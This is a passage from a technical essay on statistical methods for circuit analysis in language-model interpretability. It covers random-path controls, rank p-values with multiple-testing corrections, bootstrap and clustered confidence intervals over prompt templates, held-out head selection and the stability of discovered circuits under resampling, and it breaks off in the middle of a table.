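Edges between the two limits are undecided, and a researcher could report them as undecided. The gap narrows with more draws, and draws are quick enough here that it need not be wide. Shi and colleagues say their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU. The difference between 1,000 and 10,000 draws also seems too small to explain their main results. Greater-Than failed the stricter version of the test, but a circuit that can lose half its edges would probably fail either version.

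The Bonferroni correction also makes each edge harder to reject, especially in larger circuits, whereas in an ordinary scan of many components it makes each claim of necessity harder to establish. For a circuit with 963 edges and 10,000 draws, the limit falls from 89.1% to about 88.8%. The correction limits the chance of wrongly calling any edge unnecessary. This suits a researcher who wants to be sure before declaring that a published circuit has excess parts, but it is less suitable for one who wants to be sure that every edge in a diagram belongs there.

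The choice of q* has a much larger effect than either the correction or the number of draws. An irrelevant edge whose effect is typical of the reference distribution is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so it has about a 13% chance of landing above 87.1% and staying in the circuit. Among 50 such edges, six or seven would stay. Increasing the draws to 10,000 reduces this only to five or six, and no number of draws brings it below five, because 10% of such edges lie above the 90th percentile. The corrected α of 0.001 limits errors about an edge's percentile, but not the share of irrelevant edges that stay in the circuit.

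To keep the chance of admitting any of 50 irrelevant edges below 5%, a researcher would have to require each edge to beat about 99.9% of the reference distribution. That cutoff depends heavily on the few largest reference effects, so if a few reference edges turn out to matter after all, their effects will determine which edges pass.

### Whether random paths are irrelevant

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their assumption that a random path adds nothing to the circuit's performance. After they ablated the IOI, Greater-Than or Docstring circuit, the remaining model's scores were still related to the intact model's, with p-values of 0.01 or less. They conclude that the circuits do not contain all the information relevant to the task. Some relevant edges must then lie outside the circuits, and a random path can include them. A random path can also run through heads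 already in the circuit and bring them new information.

Relevant edges in the reference distribution make the test stricter. If 5% of the reference edges have large effects, an original edge has to beat about 95% of the irrelevant ones to reach the overall 90th percentile. If more than 10% have large effects, it has to beat all the irrelevant edges and some of the relevant ones too. A circuit can therefore appear to contain unnecessary edges partly because the researcher left necessary ones out.

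The opposite problem arises when the random paths carry almost no signal. A new path may pass through several components whose other inputs are all ablated, so little of the information entering the path reaches the output. The reference effects are then close to zero, and an edge with a tiny effect can beat nearly all of them and pass the test. Shi and colleagues describe this situation in the main text to explain their Docstring result, where they could remove a small subset of the circuit's edges without affecting faithfulness even though they had called the circuit minimal.

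Random paths may also differ from circuit edges in their position in the model. Shi and colleagues generate these paths by a random walk through the model. If each step were equally likely to go to any later component, half of all paths would skip the first half of the model in one step. Most reference edges would then lead into late layers, wherever the tested edge lies. An early edge can influence every later layer, while a late edge may affect only the output, so their typical effects can differ for reasons unrelated to the task.

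A researcher could check these assumptions by plotting the reference effects by layer, examining the paths with the largest effects, and seeing whether the verdicts change when those paths are excluded. Sampling reference edges that connect the same two layers as the original edge would remove the difference in position.

### Comparing whole circuits with random ones

Shi and colleagues also compared whole circuits with random ones, but reversed the burden of proof. A circuit passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis that it does better than at most 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

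In one comparison, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, when run alone, reproduced the model significantly more faithfully than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can include most of the model and still lack an edge that the task depends on. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given set of 24 edges about 8% of the time, and all of a set of 234 edges about twice in 100 billion. Large circuits can therefore beat large random ones mainly because the random ones almost certainly lack edges that the task needs. Shi and colleagues recognise this and plot the probability that a random circuit contains the whole candidate circuit alongside their results.

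The other comparison tested whether each circuit was necessary. They ablated the circuit and compared the change in the model's score with the change from ablating a random circuit of the same size. When they drew the random circuits only from edges outside the candidate circuit, all four circuits found in trained models did significantly more damage than the random ones. When they drew from the whole model, so that a random circuit could include some of the candidate's edges, the Docstring circuit no longer did.

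They then made the random circuits larger, expecting that ablating them would eventually do more damage than ablating the candidate. The candidate's advantage shrank steadily under zero ablation but stayed constant under symmetric token replacement, a form of resample ablation in which the corrupted prompt has similar words in place of the key ones. For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone.

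The way token replacement works helps explain this odd result. Ablating every edge produces the model's output on the corrupted prompt. For IOI, that prompt contains different names, so the model should favour neither "Mary" nor "John" and the logit difference should be near zero. Ablating only the circuit leaves a mixture of signals from both prompts, which could push the logit difference below zero. If it fell from 3.56 to −0.5, the squared change would be 16.5, compared with 12.7 for a fall to zero, and the circuit would seem more necessary than the whole model.

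Shi and colleagues also consider whether every edge in the circuit is essential, in which case ablating a random circuit that included any of them would do about as much damage. The minimality results count against this, since neither circuit needs all its edges. They conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with token replacement. A reference distribution does not correct for a poor choice of ablation, because the ablation can distort the results for the candidate and the controls to different degrees.

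### Matched controls and the number of draws

A study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shows that whether a drop beats the controls depends heavily on the number of controls and how closely they match the candidate. Researchers often look for "visual heads" in these models by ranking attention heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tried 12 versions of this ranking on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, varying the kind of question, the set of images and the tokens whose attention they measured. They took the top 100 heads from each version.

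To test necessity, they stopped each set of heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell on 400 multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with unrelated images and subtracted the second drop from the first, to cancel any general effect of the intervention. As controls, they drew random sets from the heads outside the candidate set, with the same number in each layer as the candidate set, so that it would not score higher just because its heads are in influential layers.

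They calculated a rank p-value, (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of control sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the candidate. This tests a different null hypothesis from the one Shi and colleagues use. It assumes that the candidate is another draw from the reference distribution, and gives the probability of ranking so high by chance. An edge that beats 88% of its reference edges has a rank p-value of about 0.12, so it would count as unproven under this test whether there were 1,000 reference edges or 10,000.

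The rank p-value has a lower limit set by the number of controls. With 20 control sets, a candidate that beats them all gets 1/21, or 0.048, however large its effect. That is below 0.05 for a single test, but Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with α/12, the next with α/11, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For any set to pass, the smallest p-value had to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which is impossible with 20 controls.

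For two of the 12 versions, they drew 250 control sets, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/251, or 0.004. Both candidates beat all 250 and remained significant after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 12/251, or 0.048. Their effects were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average control, so the adjusted p-value only just passes because 250 draws cannot produce a lower one, not because the evidence is weak.

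Five other versions also beat all 20 of their control sets, but they could not have passed the correction with fewer than 239 control sets each. Their failure to pass is therefore not evidence that those heads are unnecessary.

The same arithmetic applies to circuits. To test each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with a Bonferroni or Holm correction, a researcher would need at least 2,879 controls before any head could pass. Testing 32,000 edges would take about 640,000 controls, which is feasible only if many edges share the same reference distribution. Researchers can reduce the number by testing fewer components, or they can assume a shape for the reference distribution and calculate tail probabilities from it, but then they have to trust that shape well beyond the values they have observed.

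A single control is much less reliable than 20. Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether they could steer the model's answers by forcing a set of heads to attend to a chosen part of the image. The highest score for any of their 12 discovered sets was 0.173. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single control could have made that discovered set look much better or much worse than random. Compared with all the controls, none of the 12 sets steered significantly better than random heads. Two other 2026 papers on visual heads each relied on a single random draw.

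A set of heads might beat random sets because it is important to the model in general, with no special role in reading images. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also compared the visual heads with sets likely to cause general damage, including whole layers and heads that attend mostly to text. These scored at most 0.025 for necessity, compared with 0.125 for the visual heads. The effect also remained when the random sets were matched on how much attention they pay to the image. These results support a specific role for the two sets, but the test concerns 100 heads at a time and does not establish that any one of them is necessary.

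### Adding a size cutoff

A component with a high rank has an unusual effect, but not necessarily a large one. If the reference effects are all near zero, an edge that contributes a thousandth of a logit can beat them all. A component may also rank low because the reference effects are large, yet still cause a drop that matters to someone studying the behaviour. One remedy is to require a component to pass both a size cutoff and a statistical test.

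*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) describes this approach in its abstract. It combines a global threshold, which selects edges by their marginal contribution, with a second threshold based on a null hypothesis. The second threshold controls family-wise error, the probability of making at least one false claim across all the edges tested. The stated aim is to avoid "ghost" components, which a ranking selects but which fail when researchers intervene on them.

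The kind of error that family-wise error control limits depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that an edge has no effect, the method limits the chance of including any irrelevant edge in the circuit. If it is that an edge is necessary, as with Shi and colleagues, the method limits the chance of wrongly excluding any necessary edge. Researchers still have to choose the size cutoff in both cases.

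### What a comparison with random components leaves open

A circuit may reproduce the behaviour badly even if every edge beats its reference distribution. The induction circuit passed the minimality test, but it did better than the full model on only 3% of inputs. An equivalent circuit would do better on about half. The induction circuit's edges may all be useful, with others that the model relies on missing.

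Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because two edges both fail the test if each can substitute for the other. Edges that fail individually may therefore not be safe to delete together, which makes the cumulative removals for IOI and Greater-Than useful. Wang and colleagues' set K deals with this redundancy, but their test has no reference distribution. One could combine the two approaches by ablating K before measuring both the candidate and the reference edges, but a researcher who searches for a favourable K for the candidate would have to run the same search for every reference edge.

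Drawing more reference edges gives a more precise rank for an edge on the researcher's chosen prompts, but it also leaves open whether the edge would rank as high on others. Kadir and Sonntag report both a comparison with controls and confidence intervals over questions, and the two do not always agree. Five versions beat all 20 of their controls, but two of those five had 95% confidence intervals over the 400 questions that included zero. In one of the two, the estimated effect on the probability of a right answer was 0.017, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.044. This small estimate ranked first because the average control was so close to zero, but a different sample of questions could have given an effect of zero.

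## The view that each drop needs a confidence interval over prompts

Researchers who take this view judge an ablation by the whole confidence interval around its mean drop, because another sample of prompts would have given a different mean. They still have to choose a cutoff for how large a drop matters, but they can also conclude that the prompts they tested are not enough to tell whether this one does.

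With a cutoff of 0.036 logits, the 1% figure from the IOI work, the three invented examples used earlier give three different results:

| Prompts | Mean drop | 95% interval | Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.85 | Contains the cutoff | Undecided |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.51 | Above the cutoff | Necessary |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 to 0.013 | Below the cutoff | Too small to matter |

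An interval can exclude zero and still contain the cutoff. If it runs from 0.01 to 0.08, for example, the component has some effect, but the interval doesn't settle whether that effect is large enough to matter.

If components that push against the right answer are also of interest, the researcher needs a second cutoff at −0.036 and can call a component negligible only if its interval lies between the two cutoffs. This is an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the effect is small. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) notes that failing to reject a null hypothesis is not an equivalence test. The researcher should also choose the bounds before seeing the data, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does when testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. Otherwise it is easy to pick bounds that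 fit the interval.

With only a few prompts, the interval is wide and the interval rule's verdict is "undecided". Shi and colleagues' minimality test instead keeps an edge unless there is enough evidence to reject it.

### Computing the interval by bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much the mean drop would vary between samples by redrawing from the sample the researcher already has:

1. Run the intact and ablated models on the same n prompts, and record the drop on each prompt.
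2. Draw n of these drops at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean of the drops drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting means as the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling the drops, rather than the two sets of scores separately, keeps each prompt's intact and ablated scores paired. Under resample ablation, each original prompt should also stay paired with its corrupted version. If the researcher tries several corrupted versions of each prompt, they should average that prompt's drops before resampling, because those drops are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the same averaging when a model answers one question several times.

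For the five drops in the worked example (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.1), there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered draws, so one can calculate the percentiles exactly. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.02 to 0.68. The t-distribution gave an interval from −0.25 to 0.85, which is more than 1.5 times as wide. The bootstrap interval is narrower because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few prompts.

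Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal distribution both contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time. The simulations used right-or-wrong scores, so the shortfall may differ for logit differences, which vary continuously. With a few dozen prompts or fewer, the t-interval is safer for a mean drop.

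*Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes the bootstrap as unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, since the standard error formula gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median drop or a drop expressed as a percentage of the intact model's score.

It is also easy to misapply. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used it to remove edges whose EAP-IG scores were inconsistent between samples. They redrew the data B times, rescored every edge each time, and kept an edge only if the whole of this interval lay beyond a threshold:

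mean ± 1.96 × s/√B

Here s is the standard deviation of the B bootstrap scores, which is already an estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by √B gives the precision of the mean bootstrap score, which improves with more runs even if the number of prompts stays the same. With the 10 runs used, the interval is about three times too narrow, and with 1,000 it would be about 32 times too narrow.

An edge that passes the filter has not passed a test at the 95% level, but the filter can still be useful in practice. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it raised the circuits' task performance score from 2.93 to 3.19. But it also more than doubled a measure of how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's, from 0.041 to 0.097.

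### Prompts that share a template

The procedure above treats prompts as independent, but prompts from one template differ in only a few words. If a head matters more in one kind of sentence than in another, 100 prompts from a single template mostly repeat the same information.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* deals with this by using clustered standard errors. For drops grouped by template, the formula is

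SE = (1/n) × √(sum over templates of (sum of that template's deviations from the overall mean)²)

If the drops within a template tend to deviate in the same direction, their sum is large and the standard error grows. Suppose that the first and fourth prompts in the worked example came from one template and the other three from another. The deviations add up to 0.9 for the first template and −0.9 for the second, which gives a standard error of √1.62/5, or 0.25. If each prompt had its own template, the same formula would give 0.18. (The earlier figure of 0.20 includes a small-sample correction that this formula leaves out.)

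The adjustment can be large in real evaluations. For Anthropic models, the guide reports clustered standard errors about three times as large as the ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.9 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, but only 1.1 on another reading test.

The bootstrap version resamples whole templates. For IOI, the researcher would draw 15 templates with replacement, include every drop from each one drawn, and calculate the mean. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

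Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much templates matter using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The scores come from a small mathematics model, and each evaluation used 100 problems:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score | Whole-template bootstrap intervals containing it |
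|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the true uncertainty more than tripled. Resampling templates corrected most of the error but became less reliable as the number of templates fell. In a similar experiment with programming tasks from two software repositories, resampling whole repositories gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository, there was nothing to resample, so the intervals never contained the true score.

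These results are a concern for circuit analysis, where datasets often have very few templates. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the Greater-Than dataset has just one. Conmy and colleagues also used only one for IOI. With such data, a researcher can calculate how much the drop varies between names or years but cannot estimate how much it would vary between templates.

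Even the 15 IOI templates overlap. In Wang and colleagues' list, three templates differ only in their opening words ("Then", "Afterwards" and "After the lunch"). Two others differ only in whether "afterwards" begins a new sentence. Each template also comes in two versions, one for each order of the names. A researcher who resamples templates should keep the two versions together, and could reasonably group the near-duplicates as well.

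How much this matters depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in drops that comes from differences between templates. With m prompts from each template, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics problems and about 0.03 for programming tasks grouped by repository. A set of 150 IOI prompts, ten from each template, would give about as much information as 20 independent prompts at the higher value and about 115 at the lower one.

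With 15 templates, adding more prompts from each cannot reduce the standard error below σ√(ρ/15), where σ is the standard deviation of the drops and ρ is the correlation between drops from the same template. If σ is 0.5 logits and ρ is 0.034, the 95% confidence interval will always extend at least 0.047 logits on either side of the mean. The interval around a mean drop of 0.036 logits would therefore include zero even with a million prompts, and the researcher would need to write more templates to distinguish the drop from zero. No published value of ρ for ablation drops seems to be in common use, so researchers would have to estimate it from their own data.

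This limit applies only if the claim is about sentences like the ones in the templates. For a claim about exactly these 15 templates, they are the whole population, so the researcher should keep all 15 and resample prompts within each one. Qiu's variance formula similarly multiplies the variation between sources by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources used and T is the number that exist, so that part of the uncertainty disappears when t equals T. The same data can therefore support a much more precise claim about the IOI dataset than about indirect objects in English.

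### How many prompts are enough

For independent prompts, the 95% interval extends about 1.96σ/√n on either side of the mean. An observed drop d is just large enough to exclude zero when d = 1.96σ/√n, which rearranges to

n ≈ (1.96σ/d)²

For a drop of 1% of the IOI logit difference (0.0356 logits before rounding) and an assumed σ of 0.5, this gives about 760 prompts. The worked example used a σ of 0.44, which gave the earlier figure of nearly 600. Both values of σ are illustrative. Researchers should estimate σ from a pilot run, because n grows with its square.

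With 760 prompts, a researcher would still miss a true drop of this size about half the time, because the observed mean is equally likely to fall above or below the true one. Detecting the drop 80% of the time, known as 80% power, requires about 1,550 prompts under the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84.

Scanning all 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.58, so 80% power requires about 3,900 prompts. If the prompts share templates, the researcher also has to multiply that number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between drops on prompts from the same template.

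Showing that a drop exceeds the cutoff takes more data than showing that it exceeds zero, because d is then the drop's distance from the cutoff. A head with a true drop of 0.05 logits is only 0.0144 logits above the 1% cutoff, so testing that head alone with 80% power takes about 9,500 prompts. If a head's true drop equals the cutoff, the confidence interval will usually contain the cutoff however many prompts the researcher runs.

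Published datasets vary widely in size. *CIRCUS* (2026), which looks for edges that survive changes in the analysis settings, computes one summary of uncertainty from 20 prompts. Conmy and colleagues used 50 examples for IOI and 100 for Greater-Than. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts when tracing paths between heads. More recently, *CircuitKIT* used 256 prompts to find IOI circuits and another 256 to evaluate them, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew sets of 1,000 from a pool of about 10,000.

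These studies use different metrics and methods, but the formula shows roughly what each number of prompts would allow if σ were 0.5 logits and the prompts were independent:

| Prompts | Smallest observed drop that excludes zero | True drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

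Fifty prompts are enough for IOI heads with large effects, such as head 0.1, but far too few for heads with effects near 1%.

### Choosing and testing heads on different prompts

A head can have a large measured drop because it matters or because the sampled prompts happened to exaggerate its effect. If a researcher scans many heads and picks those with the largest drops, the selection includes both kinds, so the average measured drop of the selected heads is higher than their true average.

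With 100 prompts and a σ of 0.5, each head's measured drop has a standard error of 0.05 logits. If none of the 144 heads has any effect and their errors are independent, noise alone would give the top head an average drop of about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.13 logits. An ordinary 95% interval around that drop would run from about 0.03 to 0.23 and exclude zero. The top five heads would average about 0.11. In practice, the errors are correlated because every head is tested on the same prompts, and this usually makes the inflation smaller.

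The remedy is to choose heads on a discovery set of prompts and measure their drops on a held-out set. Since the researcher chose the heads without looking at the held-out prompts, chance variation in the discovery set does not bias the drops measured on the held-out set. In the example, the expected drop on the held-out prompts would be zero.

Splitting the data barely widens the confidence intervals. Using half the prompts makes the standard error 1.41 times larger, but the researcher has to correct for testing only five heads instead of 144, which reduces the interval's half-width from 3.58 to 2.58 standard errors. Measured in the original standard errors, the new half-width is 2.58 × 1.41 = 3.64, compared with 3.58 without the split. Selection also doesn't inflate the estimates from held-out prompts. The main drawback is that the discovery set is smaller, so the researcher may choose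 the wrong heads.

A random split of IOI prompts would put every template in both sets, so it would guard against luck in the choice of names but not sentences. Qiu made a similar mistake at first by separating templates within each difficulty level, even though the same original question could appear at several levels. As a result, between 28 and 37 of the original questions in the first set also appeared in the held-out set. To test whether a head matters in new sentences, the researcher has to hold out whole templates, including all their variants.

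### Huang's test of single-head ablation

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) combines held-out prompts, confidence intervals and random controls in a study of GPT-2 small. In the task, the model sees four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts, used 100 to choose heads and kept 100 for testing.

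Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 heads separately and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats. Heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 had the largest drops in the discovery set.

On the held-out prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, with a bootstrap interval from 0.353 to 0.474. This multiplies the word's probability by about 0.66. Huang compared this drop with those from 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051 nats. No set of either kind matched the chosen heads' drop, which gives a p-value of 0.001 for each comparison.

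The five heads therefore pass both checks, because their average drop is well above zero across prompts and unusual among heads. Selection also seems to have had little influence, since the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

The width of the interval implies that the average drop of the five heads had a standard deviation of about 0.31 nats across prompts. The drop is measured with a different metric from logit difference, and averaging over five heads removes some of the variation, but the estimate suggests that an assumed σ of 0.5 is at least the right order of magnitude.

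Huang then tested whether the heads matter for copying in particular or for the model's predictions in general, by subtracting the drop on simple addition problems from the drop on the copying task. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads, so ablating them also caused a drop of about 0.27 nats on addition. Random sets of heads averaged a difference of 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that the p-value was 0.078.

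Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting it whatever the result. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose from 0.078 to 0.274, though the heads still clearly beat both kinds of control on the copying task. More prompts do not necessarily reduce a p-value of this kind, because much of the variation comes from real differences between heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, heads chosen by the same procedure passed the specificity test with a p-value of 0.001. The evidence for task-specific heads is therefore good in DistilGPT2 but weak in the other model.

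The study began with an audit of existing code, which found that the code did not ablate individual heads. In GPT-2, each attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the researcher has to set its section to zero before the mixing. The code set a section to zero after the mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution.

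The drops from the two versions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The result was the same in DistilGPT2. A confidence interval would not have exposed the error, since more prompts would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Huang's remedy was a set of automatic tests that check exactly which values the ablation changes.

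GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition problems. Accuracy on addition could not fall, and accuracy on copying could stay high even if the model became much less confident. Log-probability registered changes on both tasks, so Huang used it to choose and test the heads.

The bootstrap also fails at these limits. For accuracy on addition, it gave an interval from 0% to 0%, because all 200 answers were wrong and every resample therefore contained only wrong answers. The model's true accuracy could still be above zero. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for right-or-wrong scores, would extend to about 1.9%.

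The study's main weaknesses are that it relies on zero ablation, tries only one division of the prompts and covers two closely related models. Repeating it with more prompts would not take much computing time, since the run with 500 prompts per task took about seven minutes on a laptop-class processor.

### Other wordings and other methods

Critics object that an interval over prompts can make a result look more certain than it is, because it covers only one source of uncertainty. Huang's copying prompts all have the same form, so the interval from 0.353 to 0.474 applies only to other sets of four words in that form. The drop could be quite different for longer sequences or for phrases repeated in ordinary text.

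The interval also doesn't account for the choice of ablation method. Li and Janson compared several kinds of ablation on IOI in GPT-2 small, including one that replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. For the median component, the loss under this method was only 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. If the 11% ratio applied to Huang's heads, their drop would be about 0.05 nats, far below the bottom of the interval. Nobody has shown that it does apply, since the task and metric are different, but zero-ablation results alone can't rule it out. Uncertainty about methods can also be measured. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a narrow interval, from 0.255 to 0.286, for the rate at which claims about circuits change between reasonable analyses.

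Researchers can reduce the first problem by collecting more varied prompts and resampling them by template or source. This usually widens the interval, but the interval then applies to a broader claim. The choice of ablation is harder to include because there is no population of methods to sample randomly. Researchers can instead compute a separate interval for each plausible ablation and call the component necessary without qualification only if every interval lies above the cutoff chosen for that ablation.

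## The view that only components which survive resampling should count

A confidence interval describes one component, but a circuit analysis usually produces a diagram of many. The researcher builds the diagram by applying a selection rule to thousands of estimated drops, and a different sample of prompts could change which edges the rule keeps. On this view, researchers should therefore resample the prompts repeatedly, rerun the whole search each time, and count a component only if it keeps reappearing.

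If the selection rule applies a cutoff to each edge separately, checking which edges survive resampling adds nothing to the bootstrap intervals described above. An edge's mean effect exceeds the cutoff in more than 97.5% of resamples exactly when the lower end of its 95% interval lies above the cutoff. But in most search methods, whether an edge is selected depends on other edges. Under top-n selection, an edge can lose its place because another edge's estimate rose. Researchers often build circuits from EAP-IG scores with a greedy algorithm, described by Nikankin and colleagues, that works backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edges that feed the components already selected. If it leaves out one edge near the output, it can also leave out everything that reaches the output only through that edge. Separate intervals for each edge would not reveal these dependencies.

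### How a cutoff magnifies small errors

Méloux and colleagues aim to estimate each edge's true mean drop over all the prompts and corruptions the task could produce. A dataset gives only an estimate for each edge, and the selection rule uses these estimates to choose the circuit, so the circuit is an estimate too.

An edge's coefficient of variation measures how much its effect varies between prompts, and is the standard deviation of the effect divided by the absolute value of its mean. When the effects were computed exactly, by running every ablation, for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the coefficient was often near 0.5. With EAP's gradient-based estimates it often exceeded 1, which means that the standard deviation of an edge's score was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

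With 100 independent prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives the average a standard error of 0.5/√100, or only 5% of the mean. Whether an error of that size matters depends on how close the edge's average is to the cutoff. The table shows how often an edge would pass, assuming normally distributed errors.

| True effect | Kept, coefficient of 0.5 | Kept, coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the cutoff | Almost always | Almost always |
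| 5% above the cutoff | 83% | 68% |
| 5% below the cutoff | 15% | 30% |

When the coefficient is 0.5, an edge at twice the cutoff is ten standard errors above it, so the search almost never loses that edge. An edge 5% above the cutoff is less than one standard error away, and the search loses it about one time in six.

Suppose a model has 20 edges of each kind in the table. Two searches, each using a different set of 100 prompts, would each find about 40 edges and share about 34 of them. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Here it would be about 0.76, or 0.65 with a coefficient of 1, even though both searches found all 20 of the strong edges. More prompts would increase agreement, because a smaller standard error leaves fewer edges close enough to the cutoff for noise to move them across it.

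### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks. In the last of these, the model chooses the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. For each combination of task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

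The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error under bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
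| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Reported average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

These overlaps are far above chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* puts the expected overlap between two random sets of 200 edges in GPT-2 small at about 0.003. But two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 still share only 72% of their edges.

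The three averages are not directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which they considered too simple. That task had some of the highest overlaps under bootstrap, so including it raises the bootstrap average. Without that task, the averages are about 0.43 for bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

New datasets gave much more consistent circuits than bootstrap samples did. Circuit error was also lower with new datasets. For IOI in the ordinary Llama model, it was 0.15, compared with 0.66 for bootstrap samples. This is odd, because the averages of a new dataset of the same size and from the same source should vary about as much as those of a bootstrap sample. The gap therefore suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, such as their size or how they were generated. Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that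 the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise, but new datasets have sampling noise as well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum for calling a circuit stable: a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges. Only one of the eight combinations passes, the subject-verb circuit in GPT-2 small. In the paper's comparison of methods, EAP-IG's circuit for that task has only one edge.

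The threshold is also harder for small circuits to reach. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 6/8, or 0.75, and several of the circuits in this study were about that size. Reporting how often each edge appeared is more informative than reporting the average overlap, because it shows whether the whole circuit is unstable or only a few borderline edges are.

### Changing the method or the corruption

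Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method. They changed how they made the gradient estimates, whether they summed scores over prompts or took the median, and which values replaced the ablated edges. They then compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the set.

Some of the overlaps were very low, but the index can be misleading when circuits differ in size. The table's counts of shared edges follow from the reported circuit sizes and overlaps.

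| Model and task | Edges in this circuit | Edges in the median circuit | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
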